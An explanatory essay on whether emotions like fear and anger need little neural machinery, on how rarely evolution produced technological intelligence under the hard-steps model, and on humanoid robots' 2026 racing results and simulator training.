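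Some animals escape danger with machinery hardly more elaborate. In crayfish, squid and goldfish, a few neurons, or even one, can set off an escape. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, did not count these "command neurons" as emotion circuits, because their effect is usually all-or-none, ends quickly and depends closely on one kind of stimulus. An animal can therefore escape danger with less machinery than an emotion requires.

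William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) looked for the four properties in fruit flies. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), they reported what flies did when a shadow repeatedly passed over them, as a predator's might. The arena was 30 millimetres across, and according to Vice each test lasted about five minutes and included roughly ten shadows.

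More shadows made the flies run faster and hop more, and occasionally they froze. A shadow also scattered hungry flies from a patch of food. They stayed away for a while after it had gone, and for longer after more shadows. The researchers concluded that the shadows produced a lasting internal state, possibly analogous to fear in mammals. In Caltech's *Do fruit flies have emotions*, Gibson said the experiments could not settle whether flies have feelings.

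The team could describe this behaviour with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each stimulus and drains away in between. Suppose each shadow adds 1 unit, the level halves every 10 seconds, and the fly returns to its food when the level falls to 0.5. After one shadow, the fly stays away for 10 seconds. Four shadows in quick succession raise the level to 4, so the fly stays away for 30 seconds while the level falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

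A robot would need to store only one number to do this. If Braitenberg's coward stored such a number, and the number also interrupted whatever else the cart was doing, the cart would have at least a rudimentary form of all four properties. So either affective states need little machinery, or the list of properties is too easy to satisfy. Anderson and Adolphs wrote that a robot that imitates emotional behaviour has no emotion if it lacks a central state. That does not rule out emotion in the improved cart, because its stored number is a central state that causes its behaviour. They also allowed that engineers might one day build approximations of such states.

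But a simple equation can describe behaviour that comes from a more complicated mechanism, and newer fly experiments suggest this is the case here. In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) studied anger's counterpart in flies. They genetically modified neurons to fire under red light. With two females kept apart by a sliding door, they stimulated one type of neuron for 30 seconds, waited 10 minutes and removed the door. The flies still spent more time butting and shoving each other than unstimulated flies did. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute wait, the effect was gone.

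The stimulated neurons went quiet soon after the light went off, so their own firing did not sustain the aggression. Silencing a second type of neuron made no significant difference, so the two types were not sustaining it by exciting each other either. In another pairing, one type of neuron caused aggression only while the light was on and the other caused none, but stimulating both together caused aggression that lasted. The researchers did not know what maintained the state, but suggested that it might be neurons further along the pathway or slow-acting chemical signals. A fly's whole brain has only about 140,000 neurons, so the mechanism is small, though it is harder to understand than one stored number.

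### Switching on an attack in mice

Aggression in mammals also depends on small groups of cells. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes experiments that provoked aggression in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, mating and other basic drives. But the current also excites fibres passing through the region, so these experiments could not show exactly which cells were responsible.

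Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used a virus to give neurons in one part of the hypothalamus a light-sensitive protein, then switched the neurons on with light from an optical fibre. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, this part measures about 0.7 by 0.4 by 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres in a mouse. A box of that size would have a volume of roughly a tenth of a cubic millimetre, compared with several hundred cubic millimetres for the whole brain.

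Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males. With the light on, 11 of 16 males attacked them within four or five seconds, and 9 of those 11 did it again in a second session days later. Two of eight mice attacked an inflated glove that lay still, and six of eight attacked it when someone moved it. The light caused no attacks when the researchers put the light-sensitive protein only into neighbouring regions.

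They also tried silencing the same cells instead, using a drug. The mice took longer to start fighting and fought for less time, and a quarter did not attack at all. They balanced on a rotating rod as well as before, so the drug had not simply made them clumsy or tired. Eight days later their aggression was back to normal.

These results are strong evidence that a small group of cells can start an attack and that normal fighting depends on those cells, but not that the group contains everything an attack needs. When a mouse was alone, the light did little except occasionally make it explore more. To attack, the mouse still had to find a target, chase it and bite, often going for the intruder's back, and other parts of its brain and body did that work. In Moravec's terms, the light triggered a simple response that relied on sensorimotor skills that are hard to build. Braitenberg's carts don't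 need those skills because they roll on wheels across an empty floor.

Whether a mouse attacks also depends on what else it is doing and on the state of its body. Before mating, low levels of light made males attack females in over 80% of trials. During mating, the same light often had no effect, although light four times as strong still provoked attacks in five of seven animals. Many of the cells that fired when a male intruder appeared fell silent near a female. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) linked attacks on mouse pups to the attacker's hunger and hormones. During those attacks, activity in another part of the hypothalamus followed the animal's long-lasting aggressive state more closely than any single attack. A mouse's anger therefore has to compete with its other needs, as Minsky expected of any system with several goals.

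### Knowing what to be afraid of

An animal has to flee often enough to avoid being eaten, but not so often that it starves. Fleeing is therefore useful only if something triggers it at the right time, and the amount of machinery the trigger needs varies enormously.

A shadow that grows quickly is one of the simplest triggers of fear. In mice, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, receives signals directly from the retina and builds up evidence that something is approaching. Other midbrain cells receive this signal, and once it is strong enough the mouse freezes or runs, depending partly on how close it is to shelter. Adolphs explained that cells in the superior colliculus typically respond to a visual stimulus within 40 to 60 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate analysis, but he added that the circuit also needs input from the visual cortex.

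Evolution can build in slightly more specific triggers too. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested flies from laboratory stocks that had lived without predators for decades. The flies still avoided a caged jumping spider and a caged mantis, which suggests that recognising a threat does not always require a large brain or much learning. But the flies may have reacted to some simple feature of the predators, such as how they moved, and a robot that relied on the same feature might flee from harmless objects that shared it.

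The amygdala, a part of the brain long associated with fear, depends on much more processing. In primates it typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds to respond to something the animal sees. Adolphs attributed the delay to its inputs, which come mainly from late stages of the visual system, where the brain has analysed the image heavily, and from frontal areas that supply context and goals. A robot that recognised danger this way would first need most of a working visual system, and vision was what made the Stanford Cart so slow.

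People without a working amygdala can still panic. A woman whom researchers call SM lost hers to a rare disease. She showed no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or haunted houses, and none when someone held her up at knifepoint. Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other women with similar damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks as their hearts raced (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal*, 2013). Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked, and The Psychologist noted that the patients felt more fear than the nine who didn't.

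Before the gas arrived, many of the healthy volunteers also began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients stayed calm. The sight of the equipment did not frighten them, although they could panic about suffocating. Three patients are too few to show how common this pattern is, but their panic attacks prove that people can panic without an amygdala. The pattern also fits what the brain has to detect in each case. Too much carbon dioxide in the blood is a chemical signal that one kind of receptor may be enough to detect, whereas a person has to know what a mask is for to fear it.

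Some threats can't be seen in an image. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* describes how the neuroscientist who wrote it feared a school bully in the street, but less in a classroom with teachers present, and felt anxious just walking past the bully's house. The neuroscientist's laboratory studied this kind of inference in rodents. The animals first learned that two harmless signals went together, and later one of them came with something unpleasant. They then treated the other signal as a threat too, although it had never come with anything bad. This depended on the medial prefrontal cortex, which guided simpler associations in the amygdala.

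Human brain scans also suggest that much of the brain takes part in responding to threats. *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* (2026) identified several widespread patterns of activity that came and went as a threat moved nearer or farther away. Near misses, for example, came with more activity in the anterior insula and less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Scans cannot show which of these areas are necessary for a response, but such patterns are hard to reconcile with a single fear module. In *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, Fellous (2004) made the stronger claim that no set of brain areas could be removed to abolish fear and leave everything else intact.

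This may resolve the problem that fear posed for the long-optimisation argument. Running away may never have needed much refinement. Natural selection could instead have spent hundreds of millions of years refining the ability to recognise when to run, so that animals fled from hawks but kept eating when a cloud passed. That would explain why it was easy to build robots that flee but hard to make them recognise what to flee from. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured how long selection worked on each part.

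### Whether a defensive response is fear

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on the amygdala, objects to calling these responses fear. In his view, animals have survival circuits that detect danger and organise a defence, while fear is a conscious experience that needs further processing, so a rat's freezing is evidence of a survival circuit and not of felt fear. According to Anderson and Adolphs, LeDoux suggested in 2012 removing the word "emotion" from scientific vocabulary. They replied that this would leave researchers without a common subject, and that scientists had learned a great deal about vision from animals without explaining conscious sight.

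The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees more deeply with the usual picture. She argues that the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to interpret the body's state and surroundings. A pounding heart can become fear, anger or excitement depending on which concept a person applies. If she is right, fear is no older than the ability to form the concept, and an animal that flees may not be afraid. According to the essay in The Transmitter, theories of this kind are hard to connect to particular brain mechanisms and impossible to test in animals.

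Theorists of basic emotions take the other side. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere share a small set of emotions, including happiness, fear, anger, disgust and sadness, and recognise them in one another's faces. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced emotions to brain pathways that all mammals inherit. *The Emergence of Emotion* takes a position in between. It suggests that nearly everyone rediscovers the pattern we call fear, because bodies that repeatedly face threats have to coordinate the same kinds of response each time.

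How much machinery fear needs depends on which of these theories is right. If Panksepp is right, fear is ancient and many animals feel it. If LeDoux is right, only the defensive response is ancient, and the feeling may have come much later. If Barrett is right, fear takes roughly as much machinery as learning human concepts, which would place it closer to language than to walking. The three Iowa patients don't settle the question. They reported real panic, so the feeling does not depend on the amygdala, but they also had language and a lifetime of concepts to help them interpret a racing heart.

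Under all three theories, many animals have the defensive response, which is enough for the argument from evolution. No one has found a way to measure the feeling in experiments with mice or flies.

### Guilt, jealousy and the lack of a living body

Fear and anger are also the examples that best support the claim that emotions need little machinery. Fellous pointed out that guilt and shame require a sense of self, including the ability to judge one's own states. A person who feels guilty about breaking a friend's cup has to know that the cup mattered to the friend, that the accident was avoidable and that the friend may now think less of them. Nobody has produced guilt in a machine with only two sensors and crossed wires. Anderson and Adolphs likewise thought that some social and moral emotions might be unique to humans, and that flies probably don't feel pride or embarrassment.

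Recognising an emotion's outward signs is much easier than understanding its cause. Evans described a program by Irfan Essa and Alex Pentland that correctly identified six emotions from people's faces 98% of the time. But the volunteers were only pretending to feel them, and a program can label a face as sad without any information about what caused the sadness, such as a funeral.

Moss (2016) argued in *Genes, affect, and reason* that machines cannot have human-like emotions, however well they imitate the behaviour. He wrote that emotions in living things serve survival and reproduction, and work through hormones, the nervous system and the rest of the body. Jealousy, sexual attraction and a parent's attachment make sense for creatures that find mates and raise children. A robot does neither, so a program that copies the behaviour has "affect in name only". In his example, a robot looking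 after children in a playground could call out when a child ran too fast, but it would not share the child's delight in running or a mother's sense of when the risk was worth taking.

Roboticists have mostly answered by defining emotion by what it does. Moss himself quoted the reply of Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, who designed emotions for social robots. They argued that these emotions were not fake, because they helped a robot choose what to attend to and what to do, but did not claim that they were indistinguishable from human emotions. In *Emotions*, Arbib and Fellous argued more generally for describing emotion without reference to what an organism is made of or how it evolved. On their account, emotion organises behaviour within an agent and communicates with others. A scream, for example, carries almost no information about the danger but strongly affects everyone who hears it.

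Fellous thought engineers could easily implement several of these functions, such as deciding which task comes first and shifting resources to it, and some computers already had them in 2004. But he called them "engineering hacks" because they did not interact with one another. For example, a robot might have an alarm that interrupts its work and a face that can look frightened, without the alarm affecting the face. He thought connecting such functions would be the start of an emotional system.

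Moss's argument works much better for jealousy and parental love, whose purpose is hard to state without mentioning mates or children, than for simple fear. He conceded that a robot might "worry" about a low battery. Falling voltage is an internal signal that the robot will soon stop working, and it plays nearly the same role as rising carbon dioxide did for the Iowa patients. An engineer could program the robot to respond by interrupting its errand and going to a charger, as the cybernetic turtles of the 1940s did. We can't determine whether the robot would feel anything from a description of what the emotion does.

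The claim that evolution produced emotion easily is therefore well supported for the defensive or aggressive response, provided the animal can already move. The rarity argument also fits this response, which is common in nature and which engineers could imitate early. But the argument gives no reason to expect that guilt or shame will be easy to imitate, because those emotions may be as rare as technological intelligence. It also gives no basis for a forecast about feeling, since nobody knows how many species have it.

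## How rarely evolution produced technological intelligence: evidence from the history of life

The evidence on fear and anger supports one half of the argument from evolution, that some abilities were easy to evolve. The other half is that technological intelligence was hard to evolve, since only one species has it. Whether its rarity is a sign of difficulty depends on why no other species evolved it.

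### What evolved once and what evolved many times

Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, but every ability in this table appeared within the last billion years. The dates are rough.

| Ability | First appearance | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Between 1 billion and 560 million years ago | Usually counted as one |
| Image-forming eyes | More than 500 million years ago | Perhaps 40 |
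| Legs | More than 500 million years ago in the ancestors of insects and crabs, about 370 million in vertebrates | At least two |
| Powered flight | More than 320 million years ago in insects, later in pterosaurs, birds and bats | Four |
| Flaked stone tools | About 3.3 million years ago | One, among human ancestors and their close relatives |
| Art | About 80,000 years ago | One, in the same group |
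| Science and industry | The last few centuries | One |

The number for eyes is an old estimate cited in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). The estimate led the biologist Ernst Mayr to conclude that evolving eyes is "not at all improbable". But these origins were less independent than the number suggests. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that all animals with eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control eye development, and that their common ancestor already had both.

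Cleverness also evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories and the ability to use tools. Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which the same cue meant different things in different places, so an animal could choose correctly only by remembering where it had learned each meaning.

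Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and pass on their methods. Elephants, which separated from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, many whales and dolphins have abilities strikingly like those of primates, although their brains expanded in very different ways.

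Chimpanzees also use tools, but they are not an independent case, because their ancestors and ours were the same animals until about six million years ago. The independent cases show that problem solving and simple tool use evolved several times. None of these other lineages accumulated inventions to the point of engineering.

### What a single case can show

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it before long. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument, which supports the opposite conclusion to the rarity argument.

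Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Our existence proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but it may therefore be no evidence that evolution does so easily. This is an observation selection effect, and it also applies to the earlier steps our evolution required, such as the origin of life and the development of nervous systems.

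The observation selection effect does not apply to crows, because people could have evolved on a planet where every bird was stupid. The cleverness of crows is therefore evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a tool-using brain is not extraordinarily hard. Shulman and Bostrom cautioned that a crow's brain might work in a way that cannot be extended to human level, just as a chess program cannot be extended to run a business. They also cautioned that the wormlike ancestor might have had some lucky feature that all its clever descendants inherited.

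How much evidence our own existence provides about how rarely evolution produces technological intelligence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in room 7. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

- *Self-Sampling Assumption*: She should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in rooms 1 to 10, but after tails only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.
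- *Self-Indication Assumption*: She should also treat the fact that she exists as evidence that many people exist. Before she sees her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two are equally likely.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, at least if we treat ourselves as a random pick from intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even if all other evidence favoured intelligence being hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not that hard. The assumption also implies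 that anyone who gives an infinite universe any chance should be certain that the universe is infinite, which many people find absurd.

Neither rule lets us infer from our existence that intelligence is hard to evolve. That claim needs other evidence, and the best-known candidate is timing.

### Why unlikely steps come out evenly spaced

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars have little to do with each other, so he saw no reason for intelligence to take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually took far less time, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

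In Carter's model, the delay comes from hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compared them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

1. *One step.* Suppose a step has the same small chance of happening every year and takes τ years on average. If the habitable window T is much shorter than τ, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/τ.
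2. *Several steps.* If n steps could happen in any order, the chance that all of them happened in time would be T/τ₁ × T/τ₂ × … × T/τₙ. They have to happen in one particular order out of n! (1 × 2 × … × n), so the chance is Tⁿ/(n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ). Only T depends on the length of the window, so the chance is proportional to Tⁿ.
3. *The spacing.* On a planet where all the steps happened, no moment was much likelier than another, so their dates are like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. Bend the line into a circle and the place where its ends meet becomes one more point. The n + 1 points cut the circle into n + 1 arcs, and since no arc is special, each has an average length of T/(n + 1).

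If a planet stays habitable for 6 billion years and needs three steps with average waiting times of 60, 100 and 600 billion years, the separate chances of the steps happening in time are about 10%, 6% and 1%. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 6 in 100,000. Only one of the six possible orders works, so about 1 planet in 100,000 succeeds. Doubling the habitable period would raise that chance about eightfold. On the planets that succeed, the steps happen on average after 1.5, 3 and 4.5 billion years, leaving 1.5 billion years at the end. Each step takes the same time on average on these planets, even though one is ten times as unlikely as another.

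Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The two easiest locks open quickly. The other three would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but when the burglar opens all five within the hour, those three take about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Someone who hears only about successes can't tell from these times which lock was hardest.

The time left over does hint at the number of steps, because it should also average T/(n + 1). When Carter thought Earth had five billion habitable years left out of ten, he estimated one or two steps. Later climate studies suggested that the warming Sun will make Earth too hot in about one billion years, and one billion out of six implies about five steps. Carter accepted any number from four to eight. His candidates included photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human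 civilisation, with gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years between them. He warned against reading too much into how well these dates fit the formula, because individual dates should vary by about as much as the average gap.

### How much the dates prove

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard each one was, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Their main example had four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For waiting times, they started with equal weight on every power of ten from about five minutes to 10^19 years. They then updated these weights using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that nobody would exist to observe a failure.

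The dates ruled out very short waiting times but not very long ones. This left 99.97% of the probability on waiting times so long that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence before becoming uninhabitable.

That number depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Before the researchers added any dates, their four-transition model already put 82% of its weight on chances below 1%, because the range included so many enormous waiting times. They acknowledged this and calculated what would change the result. With three transitions, for example, they would have had to cap the average waiting time at about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the weight on chances better than 10%. They thought such a cap was unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. But fossils provide no way to distinguish a waiting time of a trillion years from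 one of a trillion trillion, so the most extreme estimates of rarity come from the assumptions rather than the fossil record.

The model also doesn't explain why we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf, a small, dim star that lasts about 100 times as long. If the chance of success rises with Tⁿ, planets around red dwarfs should produce nearly all intelligent life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predicted that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, proposed instead that expanding alien civilisations will fill the universe before latecomers can evolve.

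Mills and colleagues rejected Carter's assumption that the timing of biological evolution is independent of the planet's history. They proposed that there may have been no hard steps, and that each transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it. Their main example is oxygen. They estimate that people can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59% as much oxygen as today, and that open fires need about 88%. By their estimate, oxygen first reliably reached such levels 420 to 400 million years ago. Humans and their industry would therefore have been impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history, which would explain why we appeared so late.

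Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single transition might well have waited for the right conditions. But without hard steps, he thought, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the transitions are roughly evenly spaced and that the usual gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left.

Hanson's coincidence is suggestive at most, because the model allows so much scatter that even spacing is weak evidence. But the oxygen explanation is incomplete too. It can explain why no species built furnaces a billion years ago, but not why land animals breathed suitable air for hundreds of millions of years before one did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for vertebrates on land. With the same starting assumptions, the estimates shifted towards intelligence being easier to evolve, but more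 than 60% of the weight stayed on chances below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but suggested testing it with telescopes. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

### Rare because improbable, or rare for another reason

A trait can also be unique without having been unlikely, because other lineages that evolved it may have died out. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know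 about them. This explanation works best for ancient events, so it applies less well to human technology, which is extremely recent.

In other cases, the first lineage to evolve a trait stops it from becoming established in others. Living things have evolved only two ways of harvesting light for energy, one based on chlorophyll and the other on a simpler pigment called retinal. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled both and found that chlorophyll works better in dim light and retinal in bright light. Together they leave no niche for a new system, which would start out less efficient than either, so a third might never get established even if it were easy to evolve.

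Humans may have kept other species from becoming the dominant tool-user by filling that role themselves, and they may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. The first species to develop technology is therefore likely to be the only one. This would explain why only one such species exists now, but not why no crow or octopus developed technology in the hundreds of millions of years before humans filled the role.

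Technological intelligence may have evolved rarely because the benefits of more intelligence seldom outweigh the disadvantages. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses around a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest. A baby's large head makes birth dangerous, and children depend on adults for well over a decade. Shulman and Bostrom noted that learning is also less useful to animals that are likely to die young. Most octopuses live only a year or two and spend little of that time with others they could learn from. Dolphins live long, social lives but have no hands. A cleverer brain would require more food, and octopuses and dolphins would have few ways to use the added intelligence to get it.

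The hard-steps model does not distinguish between two reasons why intelligence might rarely evolve: selection may work against it, or the necessary mutations may be rare. The model's yearly chance of success combines how often a suitable variant appears with how likely that variant is to spread. Suppose mutations for a somewhat larger brain appear in every generation of crows, but the birds that carry them starve slightly more often. A larger brain could then take billions of years to evolve even though the mutations are common. The wait could be just as long if the right combination of genes almost never occurred, and the fossils would look the same in both cases.

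### From ape to human

The last six million years make up about 0.13% of Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom concluded from the hard-steps model that this period contained at most one hard step. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there were five hard steps in the past five billion years and the last has only just happened. The other four fell at random over that period, so the chance that any of them fell within the last six million years is about 4 × 6 million ÷ 5 billion, or 1 in 200. If the model is right, the many differences between human and chimpanzee brains cannot each have been a hard step.

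There could still have been an unlikely step. The six million years count only from when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and the wait for the step could have begun long before that, so the short interval does not show that the step was likely. A better measure would be how long animals as clever as apes had existed, in any lineage, before one of them took that step, but nobody has a reliable date for when that period began.

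If a single barrier made technological intelligence rare, language is the obvious candidate. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that symbolic language and the genetic code were the two truly difficult transitions. Both involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. The first ape to use a sound as a symbol for an absent lion would gain nothing unless other apes already understood it, and they had no reason to develop that understanding before anyone used symbols. They present this as a conjecture, supported by a game-theoretic analysis. Others, including Steven Pinker, have argued that natural selection built language gradually, as it built the eye. If so, there may have been no single barrier.

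The last step toward technological intelligence needed little further evolution. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but science and industry are only a few centuries old. People with brains much like ours lived without engineering for almost all of that time, so the last step depended on accumulating knowledge and passing it on.

### What engineers can skip

Repeating evolution's search on a computer would take far too much computation with anything like its original methods. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. They expected that the search could be made much more efficient, since much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, but they could not say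 whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search, and what they can leave out depends on why technological intelligence is rare. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of cells with nuclei, engineers can skip them, because computers run on electricity and need no cells. If large brains demanded more than most animals could supply, that limit does not apply either. A data centre can draw more power than any animal could get from food, its size is not limited by a birth canal, and its operators can copy a trained program in minutes instead of raising each one from infancy. If the first technological species shut out its rivals, the absence of others is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to design.

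The rarity of technological intelligence in evolution is evidence that AI is hard to build only if the improbable step was finding a brain design, and if engineers have to find something similar. The evidence from crows and octopuses makes it unlikely that finding the design was the improbable step for abilities up to simple tool use. One very unlikely change may still have separated humans from other apes. But if that change was the formation of the first community of speakers, engineers can skip it by training their systems on what billions of speakers have already written.

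## What robots can do in experiments and contests

People have written almost nothing that explains how to move a leg or a finger well enough for a machine to copy it. Engineers therefore have to get sensorimotor skill, the ability to sense the surroundings and move the body to suit them, from a source other than text. By 2026 they had found a good source for running, and a humanoid robot had outrun the fastest human sprinter. Dexterity, the skilled handling of objects, has also improved faster than roboticists expected, but it is much less reliable than running.

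### Faster than Usain Bolt

The World Humanoid Robot Games are a yearly contest in Beijing for robots with a torso, two arms and two legs. The second Games, in August 2026, drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that several runners, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Sparks flew from some, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all of the runners that crashed left on stretchers.

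The winner in 2025 needed more than 20 seconds, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). Times at longer distances also fell steeply.

| Event | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | More than 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min | 50 min 26 s | About 57 min |

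Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the half-marathon, a separate race in Beijing in April. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reported that it crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to set it upright. Even so, the robots did much better than the year before, when only four of 21 finished, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025).

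Not every comparison with people was fair. A robot cleared 2.88 metres in the standing high jump, and some reports set this against Javier Sotomayor's 2.45 metres. But Sotomayor had a run-up, which makes it a different event, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) pointed out. (By the end of the Games the robots had reached 3.4 metres, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026).)

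A public race is better evidence than a company's video because the audience also sees the failures. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warned that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. In Beijing, some robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), and a weightlifting robot crashed into the judges' table, according to *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026).

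But the races tested a narrow ability. The half-marathon robots had a course to themselves, and their teams had rehearsed it. People steered 62% of the entries by remote control. The August Games required full autonomy in nearly all the track events, but a running track is very predictable ground.

The builders had also designed the machines specifically for sprinting. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the winning sprinters had fewer joints than usual in their shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles, and no wrists or hands. This made them lighter. Walter considered locomotion "mostly solved", but called the sprinters "barely humanoid".

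The robots were much slower on less predictable ground. The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, more than six times as long as the fastest robot on the flat. One of X-Humanoid's lead developers said the hardest part was controlling the whole body according to what the robot perceived around it (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*).

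Rodney Brooks dismissed the half-marathon as a publicity stunt. When a person runs one, we can infer a good deal about their balance, eyesight and resilience, and expect them to cope with an unfamiliar, crowded street. Brooks argued that the same inference fails for a robot, because its performance at one task is little evidence of its general competence.

### Learning to run in a simulator

The winning robots probably learned to run in much the same way as Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Alan Fern and Jonathan Hurst, who helped to build Cassie, trained it in a physics simulation with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program receives a higher score for better behaviour. Hurst believes Cassie was the first two-legged robot to use this method to control its running gait outdoors.

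The procedure usually goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a digital copy of the robot, with the right masses, joint limits and motor strengths. A simulator calculates how this copy moves under gravity and what happens when its feet hit the ground.
2. A neural network controls the copy. Many times a second it receives the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of the body, and it sends out a target for each motor.
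3. The engineers write a scoring rule. The copy might gain points for moving forward at the requested speed, and lose them for falling or wasting energy. At first it twitches and falls over. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the network so that movements that led to higher scores become more likely.
4. The simulator varies the conditions. In one run the floor is slippery, in another the left leg is slightly heavier or the motors respond late, and in a third something shoves the robot.
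5. The engineers copy the finished network onto the real robot.

The fourth step makes the fifth possible. No simulator matches a real machine exactly, so a network trained on a single simulated robot may make a real one fall over as soon as it takes control. If the network has learned to control thousands of slightly different simulated robots, the real one is likely to resemble some of them.

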